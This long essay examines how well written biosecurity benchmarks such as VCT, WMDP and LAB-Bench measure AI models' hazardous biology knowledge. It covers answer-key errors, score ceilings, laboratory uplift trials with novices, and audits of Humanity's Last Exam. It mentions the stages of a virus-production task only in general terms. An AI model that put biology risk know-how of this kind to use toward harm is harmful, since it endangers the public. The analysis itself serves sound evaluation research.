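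A test can fail to distinguish between high scorers even if its key is flawless. A schoolteacher and a professor of mathematics would both get full marks on an arithmetic exam for ten-year-olds, but that wouldn't mean they know the same amount of mathematics. A faulty key could even penalise the professor's extra knowledge and put the professor behind the teacher. Better checking would fix the key, but it wouldn't reveal the professor's extra knowledge, because the exam has no questions that test it.

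Donoughe's argument concerns the best scientists, and the virologists in the VCT baseline were mostly earlier in their careers. Results on World Class Biology suggest that experts can still write questions that leave models room to improve, if the questions draw on rare enough knowledge. The best score SecureBio had recorded on that test by April 2026 was 63.2%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, excluding the roughly 16% of questions the model declined to answer.

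Testing rarer knowledge makes the answer key harder to check. If only a handful of people in the world know an answer, only a handful can check it, and some of them will have been taught by others in the group. The key may therefore become less reliable just as models become good enough for its mistakes to matter. To avoid this, Donoughe proposes setting tasks that experts can't do but can still check.

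### How a wrong key limits the score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 15 of them. A solver who is always right gets credit for only the other 85, and this score of 85% is called the score ceiling.

Other solvers may match the key on some of the 15, because they make the same mistakes as the authors. Let e be the key error rate, which is 0.15 here. Let a be the solver's accuracy on the questions with a correct key, and w the share of the miskeyed questions on which the solver gives the keyed wrong answer. Then

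Score = (1 − e) × a + e × w

The first term is the marks the solver earns by being right, and the second is the marks it earns by giving the same wrong answers as the authors. The table below compares four imaginary solvers when e = 0.15. The last column shows how many of all 100 questions each solver actually answers correctly.

| Solver | a | w | Score | Really correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.0 | 0 | 85% | 100% |
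| Good, with mistakes unlike the authors' | 0.9 | 0 | 76.5% | up to 91.5% |
| Good, with the authors' mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | at most 78% |
| Has memorised the key | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 85% |

By score alone, the perfect solver ranks third. The good solver who shares the authors' mistakes scores higher, and would still do so if it shared far fewer of them. With a = 0.9, any w above about 57% is enough.

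The formula also implies that a score can be off from the true accuracy by at most e, because the two differ only on miskeyed questions. If 15% of VCT's keys were wrong, GPT-5.5's 52% could correspond to a true accuracy between 37% and 67%. The 15% is an illustration, and finding the real rate would require rechecking the questions.

Some faulty questions have two defensible answers, and the authors picked one of them. On these questions, a solver who is always right would match the key by luck about half the time. If five of the 15 faulty questions were of this kind, that solver would average 87.5% instead of 85%.

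Doctors face the same difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, point out that the comparison can't show the new test to be more accurate than the old one, which matters most when the new test is supposed to be much better. In their example from a hospital study, specialists read brain recordings with and without the patient's medical information, and the readings with that information served as the standard. If the standard was perfect, the readings without the information correctly identified about 64% of the normal cases. If the standard caught only 90% of abnormal cases and correctly cleared 98% of normal ones, the estimate from the same recordings rises to 81%.

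Mistakes in an answer key can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on how strongly they correlate with the model's own mistakes. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated classifiers of known quality and scored them against imperfect reference labels. A classifier usually looked worse than it was when its mistakes were independent of those in the labels, but it could look better when the two were strongly correlated. In the most extreme simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss got a fairly high score on a widely used measure because it shared the labels' mistakes.

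People who grade written answers introduce a related error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the observed score as sθ + α(1 − θ), where θ is the model's true accuracy, s is the share of right answers that graders accept, and α is the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose graders accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 86.5%, and one that is right half the time scores 52.5%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 34. If testers know how often graders err in each direction, they can calculate the model's true accuracy from its observed score.

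### Small mistakes under exact-match scoring

One wrong entry in the key invalidates a whole multiple-response question. If the key to the earlier question about the flat loaf had also included the paper flour bag by mistake, a solver who judged all seven statements correctly would score zero.

Suppose that 2% of the statements in the key are wrong and that the mistakes fall independently. The chance that all seven statements in a question are sound is 0.98 to the seventh power, or about 87%, so about 13% of the questions are spoiled. Longer lists do worse:

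| Wrong statements in the key | Spoiled questions, 4 statements | 7 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 40% |

The mistakes probably cluster. An author who misreads a photograph may get three statements wrong in one question, but this spoils only one question. The table therefore somewhat overstates the damage, for the same reason that the independence assumption distorts the solvers' scores.

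A solver who is always right scores about 87% against a key with 2% of its statements wrong, and so does a solver who misjudges 2% of the statements against a flawless key. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell whether the solver or the author made the mistakes.

Exact-match scoring, however, makes it harder to gain marks by sharing the authors' mistakes. If the answer key is wrong about one of a question's seven statements, a solver earns the mark only by making the same mistake and matching the key on the other six. A solver who gets 95% of the correctly keyed statements right and shares half of the authors' mistakes would match the key on about 37% of such questions, compared with about 70% of questions with no mistakes in the key.

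### Scores above the ceiling

A model can't score above the share of correct answers in the key by being right more often. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) describes this limit for software that detects whether somebody speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished their turn. Santhoshkumar estimated that 97.1% of the labels in the test set were right, and warned that accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labeller's errors. The estimate rests on 197 clips judged by a single listener, so the limit is itself uncertain. When a model exceeds it, the testers may have overestimated the number of errors.

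If the ceiling is about right, the model has probably either seen the key or learned the authors' misconceptions from the same sources they did. The types of mistake it repeats can help show which. Some errors in a key are slips, such as an author marking C when they meant D. Reading about virology would not lead a solver to C, so a model that matches many slips has probably seen the key. If it matches only plausible errors of the kind found in textbooks, it probably learned them from the same sources as the authors.

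Withheld questions, like those FutureHouse kept back from LAB-Bench, can also help show whether a model scores well because it memorised the answers or because it shares the experts' misconceptions. Memorised answers raise its score only on the public questions, while shared misconceptions should raise it about equally on both sets. Writing new questions solves the problem of a leaked key, but new questions from the same community of experts would contain the same misconceptions.

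### Why today's scores still carry information

A score is still meaningful for a model well below the ceiling, because such a model can gain marks by learning more virology, and the authors' knowledge is adequate for most questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT. For that to be the ceiling, the key would have to be wrong on nearly half of the questions, or on about 9% of the statements if each question has seven and the errors are independent. An error rate that high would be remarkable after a double-blind review.

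The results are similar on the 2026 revision of VCT, which has 279 questions. Reflection AI ran 13 openly available models on the 107 that need no image. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for the experts. Some of the missing 44 points may be due to the authors' mistakes, but models probably still have plenty of virology to learn.

This defence is much weaker for older tests. By mid-2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, with VCT the exception. If 15% of WMDP's keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 85%. o1 already scores about 87%, so a further gain of two points could be very hard to interpret.

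Errors in the key also do less harm to a ranking of models than one might expect, even when the models are only a few points apart. *BigO(Bench)*, a programming test, asks models, among other things, to predict how a program's running time grows with its input. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) estimates that about 16% of the test's labels are wrong, but points out that the same labels are wrong for every model. In its simulations, treating the errors as though each model had its own set overstated the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

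That reassurance holds as long as the models respond to the bad labels in a similar way. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of medical tests in which an imperfect standard caused little bias in the difference between two tests. Strong bias appeared when one test shared the standard's errors and the other did not. Comparing two chatbots trained on much the same text is probably fair. Comparing a chatbot with a system that had learned from its own experiments would not be, because only the chatbot would have picked up the test writers' misconceptions.

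### Answers settled by experiment

Authors can base some answers in a key on evidence rather than opinion. Someone who weighs steaks before and after cooking can write a correct answer about whether searing keeps moisture in, even without being much of a cook. The errors in ProtocolQA are a little similar, because the question writers know which errors they planted. Some of the virologists who wrote VCT questions about their own failed experiments presumably also found the cause, fixed it and saw the experiment succeed.

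How much this helps depends on what the question asks. Suppose the baker of the flat loaf buys fresh yeast, changes nothing else, and the next loaf rises, which is good evidence that old yeast was the problem. But the question asked which of seven things *could* explain a flat loaf, and the baker never tried near-boiling water or a cold kitchen. The experiment settled one statement, and the key still depends on judgement for the others. Multiple-response questions are especially prone to this problem, because a real failed experiment usually has one cause and the key needs to list several.

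Experimental facts lower e, which brings the ceiling closer to 100% and reduces the reward for sharing the authors' mistakes. A key can also contain experimental results that its authors can't explain, and a model that predicts them for reasons no expert has thought of still gets the marks. This is an exception to the claim that a key measures only agreement with its authors, but it is limited on a fixed exam because somebody has to think of the experiment and run it before the question can have an answer.

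### Recognising an answer one couldn't have produced

Experts can often judge an answer they couldn't produce, but Donoughe's argument assumes that they can't, at least on tests of the present kind. Someone stuck on a crossword clue may see at once that a friend's answer is right, because it fits the clue and the crossing letters. Experts scored higher on the version of ProtocolQA with a list of options, which suggests that biologists can also recognize correct answers they couldn't produce.

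Models can help experts find possible mistakes in their own answers. Santhoshkumar had seven AI models label 197 short recordings that a person had already labelled. On three recordings, all seven disagreed with the person in the same direction, and Santhoshkumar listened again and found that the models were right. The person could have heard the correct answer the first time but missed it. On VCT, SecureBio also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, but it doesn't say who was right.

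Marking answers against a fixed key does not include this second look. Somebody has to collect the disagreements, find experts willing to reconsider them, and correct the key. Agreement among seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from overlapping text and may have picked up the same mistake.

Rechecking only the disagreements is also one-sided. It can give the model marks for correct answers that the authors wrongly counted as mistakes, but it can't remove marks the model got for giving the same wrong answer as the authors. In the formula, it reduces the number of miskeyed questions on which the model was right and leaves the marks from w unchanged. A fair recheck would include a random sample of the questions on which everybody agreed.

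An expert's ability to recognize a correct answer also has limits. A model's explanation of why some cells died can't be checked as quickly as a crossword answer, which the crossing letters confirm in seconds. An experienced virologist may find the explanation convincing because it is well written, and may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether it is right, which can take weeks.

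## The view that a high score says little about real danger

Repeating an experiment takes practical skill, equipment and often weeks of patience, none of which an exam tests. Ho and Berg focused on this gap in a June 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out serious misuse. Ho and Berg agreed that nobody could rule out such misuse, but argued that high scores gave little positive evidence of danger. Like WMDP's creators, they found a low score reassuring, but they called a high one "highly ambiguous".

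### Why a low score is easier to read

A high score can be weak evidence of danger even when a low score rules danger out. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 models would help an amateur do serious harm. All 20 score high on a written test, because that kind of help requires the knowledge, but so do 50 of the 80 harmless models. Every model with a low score is then harmless, while a model with a high score has a 20 in 70 chance of being dangerous, or about 29%, which is not much more than the 20% chance before the test. If all 80 harmless models also scored high, the chance would still be 20% after the test.

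Ho and Berg name two obstacles that the tests leave out almost entirely, the bodily skill that comes from doing an experiment many times (a part of tacit knowledge) and the need for infrastructure. They quote virologists who point out that a suitable laboratory is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. But Ho and Berg don't think these obstacles settle the matter, because virologists who discuss the risk don't treat bodily skill as the main barrier, and many people already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that once scores are high, the tests are weak evidence for or against real danger.

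Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI is more confident that the obstacles will remain effective. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a long project fails if any one step fails. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of working, all seven will work less than 1% of the time, so the overall odds stay extremely low even if a model helps with a few of them.

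The argument is right about the absolute odds, but the relative change can be large. If a model raises three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of finishing goes from 0.8% to 4.6%, nearly a sixfold increase. The calculation also allows only one try at each step. With two independent tries per step, the chance of finishing is about 13% even if every step stays at 50% per try, and with three it is about 39%. These figures are too high, because retries take money and time, and people who don't understand why a step failed may fail again in the same way. Still, the argument depends heavily on how many tries someone gets.

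### How close each test comes to laboratory work

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. WMDP's questions are quiz-like, and LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and, in ProtocolQA, on planted errors. VCT comes closest to practice because it focuses on virology and relies on tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg are still wary of inferring from an exam that a model would help an amateur, since exams nearly always leave out the complications of real work.

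*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the complications of lab work matter. The test uses 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments, and models have to work out suitable changes themselves. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores are well below those SpaceXAI reports for its models on the open-answer ProtocolQA, but the models and the marking differ, so realism can't explain the whole gap.

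Laurent and colleagues built a successor to LAB-Bench with open answers and more realistic settings, in which a model might have to find a source or work from a file. Every model tested on both versions was less accurate on the new one in every group of tasks, by between 26% and 46%. A model's score on tidy questions is therefore a poor guide even to how it will do on more realistic ones, and neither version tests physical lab work.

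### What 153 novices managed in eight weeks

The largest laboratory test so far is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological safety filters switched off.

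The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then had to keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

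The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did so. Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about two and a half times as likely.

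Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pools the five tasks, and its result is more favourable. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related but not equal, and predicts the effect on a typical task of the same kind. It estimates that people with models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without them. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The analysis also gives about an 85% chance that models help at all.

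Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. By a rough calculation, detecting it 90% of the time would take about 450 people in each group. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but gives little evidence about a moderate one.

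There were signs of a moderate benefit from using models. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend but no significant advantage on the full set of core tasks.

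In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, to forecast the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The forecasters, including most of the specialists, overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much the models would help them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a 2026 piece for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat when they saw the result.

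### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the notebooks and chat transcripts of the novices who had models and found that many had been working from a bad plan. Difficulty with the lab work therefore doesn't fully explain why the novices failed.

The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND concentrates on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the laboratory work. It found that only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, which implied a success rate about half as high and made poor laboratory skill seem to be the problem. Many of those 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces,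 and then used wrong ones.

The 41% may overstate how much a workable plan helped, because the people who chose one were perhaps also more careful workers. Another 17 people with a workable plan still failed, so physical skill probably mattered a good deal, as did the quality of the advice. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

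This is a problem for the tests because choosing the pieces is desk work that takes no manual skill, and some of the models in the trial had already matched experts on similar problems in LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios. A likely explanation is that an exam question gives the solver all the necessary information in an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may leave out an important detail when asking a model for help. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although about two-thirds of VCT's questions include one. A novice is also poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

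Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the serious mistakes. They think a new trial could find more uplift. If they are right, the gap between scores and laboratory results will narrow as models improve, even if novices are no more skilled than before.

### The ten-person pilot and the trials nobody has run

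*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

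Those numbers are weak evidence. If the four first-attempt successes were shuffled at random among the ten people, the group with the model would get three or more of them about a quarter of the time. A specialist also guided people in both groups when they got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference. The researchers' observations are more useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how models help and where they mislead, rather than on reaching statistical significance. That would improve the explanations, but nobody can estimate from a description of ten people how often the help would work.

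Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists, or one in which novices used 2026 models. Reflection AI ran a 2026 trial that covered only planning, in which twenty novices wrote plans for a virology task. The ten who used Reflection's own model averaged 0.4, and the ten who used another company's model averaged 6.6. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, so the difference is not decisive. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

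The lack of experienced participants may be the more serious omission. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found only mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks, and notes that the size of any uplift may depend on what users already know. An expert in a neighbouring field, for example, could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that VCT and LAB-Bench use experts' terms in their questions, so a high score may be stronger evidence that a model can help a trained person than that it can help a beginner. Testing how much models help experts is hard because, as Righetti notes, expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and such work needs closer oversight.

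### Novices at a desk

Novices gain much more from models on tasks that involve no hands-on work. Zhang and colleagues set eight groups of written and computer-based tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. The ten novices who took VCT also answered the other question sets, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, took the long coding tasks, usually one each.

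Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that novices without them had, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The headline result is worded as 4.16 times the accuracy, but odds compare right answers with wrong ones. The odds rose from about one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for every five. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold, which is still a large gain.

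The novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. They scored 41.3% on the human pathogens test, about ten points above the experts, but 25.3% on the molecular biology test, about seven points below them.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had models to help them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. The novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, but a few of them had found its questions online. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on VCT unaided and says this is comparable to teams of top virologists, but it doesn't give the teams' scores.

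Novices who used models seem not to have made full use of the models' knowledge. Even when they said they were completely certain, they averaged only about 45%. A confident mistake that would lose a mark on an exam can waste several weeks in a laboratory.

Models gave novices no benefit on one task, a long virology exercise in which Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper. Those with models scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. The researchers suspect that the paper already gave novices the help a model would have provided. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right information.

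The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues used largely the same generation of models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models can't explain why only one study found a large effect. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. The desk study shows that some of a model's score carries over to the person using it, so novices can get expert answers from a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because most of its tasks were the kind of exam on which the models already did well.

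### How much knowledge is in the hands

The two sides interpret the laboratory results according to their positions in an older dispute about tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill depends on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from a mentor at the bench and cannot acquire by reading. Donoughe replies that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He accepts that how much of it can never be written down is an empirical question, and says SecureBio is still working on it.

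The dispute over tacit knowledge predates chatbots. Revill and Jefferson called it a "somewhat slippery concept" and argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. The Active Site trial supports their argument in one respect. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Video can evidently teach some things that text can't and that scientists assume people can learn only from a mentor.

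Results on the later tasks were poor enough that Olvera's argument could still be right, although the plans were also bad, which makes it hard to judge manual skill. Much of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean several things, including a steady hand, the ability to recognise sick cells and knowledge of an unpublished trick. A test can check the second with a photograph and the third with a well-informed question, and Donoughe's claim is most plausible for those two. Ho and Berg make the related point, against the sceptics, that a high VCT score should worry people who thought tacit knowledge of every kind was the barrier.

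Machines may also take over some of the manual work, since a laboratory robot has already assembled DNA from instructions that a model wrote. OpenAI also reported in December 2025 that GPT-5's changes made a common method of joining DNA 79 times as efficient. That suggests the advice was good, but doesn't show that a beginner could have carried it out.

### What it would take to put a value on a score

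Even a perfect laboratory trial would show only how much one set of models helped one set of people. To find out how much difference ten more points on VCT make, researchers would have to give similar groups models with different scores and set them the same tasks. In the existing studies, the Los Alamos volunteers used o1 and the Active Site novices could use o3, which scores higher on VCT, but the procedures differed too much to compare their success rates.

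Righetti proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether written test results still mean what people think they mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, and he says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. That may be optimistic, because each extra model needs its own group of people, and at success rates near 6% the groups would have to be several times larger than Active Site's. Four new leading models also came out during the trial.

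Better measurements could reduce the number of participants a study needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that an early mistake doesn't keep researchers from measuring performance on later parts. Researchers could then see whether a higher-scoring model helps more with planning, diagnosing a failure or the hands-on work.

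Trial conditions would still differ from those of a real attempt. Ho and Berg expect trials to exaggerate the danger if they supply a working laboratory or set too simple a task, and to understate it if real attackers are more determined and have more than eight weeks.

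## How many answers in the keys are wrong

Interpreting GPT-5.5's score of 52% on VCT requires some idea of how often the test's answer key is wrong. The debate over VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench has largely gone on without a measured key error rate for any of them. The best-studied comparison is Humanity's Last Exam, a general test with several hundred questions on biology and chemistry. Two groups reviewed those questions, and one found fault with 29% of the answers and the other with 18%.

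### What the counts show about VCT

SecureBio says models consistently disagreed with VCT's answer key in a few cases, but doesn't say how many. Ten would be about 3% of the 322 questions. The key's actual error rate could be lower than that, because the experts may have been right in some of these cases, or higher, because looking at disagreements doesn't reveal wrong answers that the models share with the key.

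A revised test, VCT-V2, came out on 24 July 2026. According to Reflection AI, 172 of its 279 questions include an image and 107 don't. The first version had 221 with images and 101 without. The text-only group grew by six, so SecureBio must have added questions or removed the images from some old ones, rather than only deleting bad questions.

At least 43 of the original questions, about 13%, are gone, but the share with faulty answers could be higher or lower. Test makers also drop questions that have leaked or that every strong model can answer, and they can keep a faulty question by correcting its key.

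The experts' scores don't help much either. If 13% of the original questions had been impossible to get right and SecureBio had repaired them all, the virologists' score should have risen from 22.1% to about 25%. Experts score 21.1% on the new version, but that figure is for the text-only questions alone, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

### Scores that stop rising

The main hint of errors in WMDP's answer key is Justen's finding that scores on its biology questions plateaued. Scores also levelled off below 100% on PubMedQA, which asks models to answer research questions with yes, no or maybe. Wrong answers in the keys would have this effect, because they would limit the score of a model that answers correctly.

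Other things can keep scores from rising. Models trained on the same papers may have learned the same error, so they all miss a question whose key is right. A question may leave out information needed to answer it. On PubMedQA, careful readers could disagree about whether the evidence justifies a "yes" or only a "maybe". A developer may have trained its model to refuse questions about hazardous biology, or removed some of that knowledge from the model, a step WMDP was meant to encourage.

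Even if wrong keys cause the plateau, we can't work out how many there are from its height alone. Suppose a model is stuck at 87%, roughly o1's score on WMDP. If it gets every correctly keyed question right and never matches a wrong key, 13% of the keys are wrong. But 5% would also fit, if the model gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches the key on 30% of the others. So would 18%, if those two figures are 95% and 50%.

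Models' answers to individual questions are more useful. If strong models from several companies all reject the keyed answer and choose the same alternative, an expert should recheck the question. If the models choose different answers, the question is more likely to be hard or vague. A plateau in scores is a good reason to start an audit. One example is the coding test SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

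### Paying for questions that models get wrong

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, which also worked on WMDP and VCT, made the exam with the company Scale AI. It excludes anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so it isn't a hazardous-knowledge test. But about 11% of its questions are on biology and medicine and 7% are on chemistry, and some come from the contributors' own experiments, as VCT's do.

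The makers wanted questions that the leading models of the time couldn't answer, so contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

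These rules favour questions with wrong keys. Suppose a pub pays for every quiz question its regulars can't answer. Someone who believes that water boils at 90 °C at sea level could submit a question with that answer and be paid, because the regulars would all say 100 °C and be marked wrong. The pub would treat their correct answers as evidence that the question is hard.

A filter that discards mostly sound questions can turn a small error rate into a large one. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If 4% of the attempts, or 2,800, had a wrong answer in the key and the models failed all of these, they would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000. The 4% is only an illustration, and some attempts were presumably new tries at the same question.

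Expert review came next and would have removed some of the errors. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the makers let them leave a solution unverified if checking it would take more than five minutes, as FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, points out. After release, the makers offered rewards for reporting errors.

They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. To find candidates, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one. This was a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but an answer counted as correct if it matched the key. The filter therefore mostly removed questions whose keyed answers had support online, which would raise the share of unsupported answers among the questions that remained.

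VCT's search filter also tends to raise the share of miskeyed questions, because a non-expert who found the right answer to one would have appeared to fail. The effect should be much smaller than for Humanity's Last Exam, whose model filter could have multiplied that share by more than five. VCT kept 322 of just over 500 submissions, so even if every faulty question survived, their share could have grown by a factor of only about 1.6. VCT's reviewers also had to check the answers.

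### Why one review found 29% and the other 18%

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed problems when it tried one on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the agent and independent specialists then examined 321 text-only questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the keyed answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes a more precise figure for contradicted answers of 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

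One disputed question is about how soon a pharmacist must use a certain container after opening it, and the keyed answer is within an hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as requiring immediate use, with the one-hour limit applying to a different type of container. FutureHouse suspects that the mistake came from slides available online, and notes that AI research tools often reach the keyed answer from the same slides. A model can therefore be marked correct for making the same mistake as the question writer.

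A less clear case is a multiple-choice question that asks what adult snakeflies eat, for which the key says nectar. FutureHouse could find no record of this, though the question's writer mentions several papers in the explanation. The writer also rules out most of the other options because they name species from New Zealand, where nobody has ever found a snakefly. So nectar may be the best option listed, even if the evidence for it is weak. Phan and colleagues say that some of their multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers sometimes judged the answers as if the questions were open-ended.

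In response to FutureHouse, the makers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They used several reviewers and let question writers defend their answers. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the keyed answer with evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. The rate would have been 25% if the makers had counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to.

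That accounts for seven of the 11 points between the two results. The other four are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two sets of questions weren't identical. The reviewers may therefore have agreed on most questions and differed mainly on how much objection it takes to call an answer wrong.

Both methods have a bias. FutureHouse's comparison with published research disfavors answers that come from unpublished experience, because there may be little in print to support them. The makers' method leaves the final decision to a process that includes the question writers, who have a reason to defend their questions. Several independent reviewers would suit VCT better than a literature search, because its makers deliberately chose questions whose answers are hard to find. A literature search would be the better choice for LAB-Bench, because many of its questions come from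 published papers and protocols.

The makers also estimated a rate for the whole public set. They had students from leading American universities solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised the kinds of questions that caused problems, and repeated the exercise with another 200. The final estimate was 15.4%, though with a sample of that size, chance alone could move it by about five points either way.

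### Cleaned-up versions of the exam

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project, reviewed all 2,500 questions and found far more to correct. Specialists and AI models checked each question, and only 668 passed unchanged. Two experts working independently then repaired the flawed questions that looked fixable, which yielded 1,143 revised questions after a further check. The other 689 remained uncertain.

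The 73% includes questions whose keyed answers may be correct. The project examined the wording of each question as well as the answer, and used the written explanation to look for contradictions. A question with a correct answer could therefore need revision because its wording left out a condition. "Uncertain" means that the reviewers couldn't establish whether the question was sound, which may happen often with rare knowledge. The result depends heavily on what an audit counts as a fault, but unclear wording can lose a solver a mark just as a wrong key can.

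Some testers have already moved to a smaller version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and gives the set a 10% weight in its overall ranking of models. FutureHouse has also released biology and chemistry questions that it checked with people and AI.

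A refined set should have fewer wrong keys, but how many fewer depends on how its makers chose and checked the questions. If they mainly dropped questions on which strong models disagreed with the key, scores would rise even if the models had learned nothing. Comparing a model's score on HLE-Diamond with an older model's score on the full exam would then exaggerate the progress between them. Phan and colleagues plan a version called HLE-Rolling that will change regularly as people report errors and submit new questions. That should make the keys more accurate, but testers would have to rerun old models on each version to keep the scores comparable.

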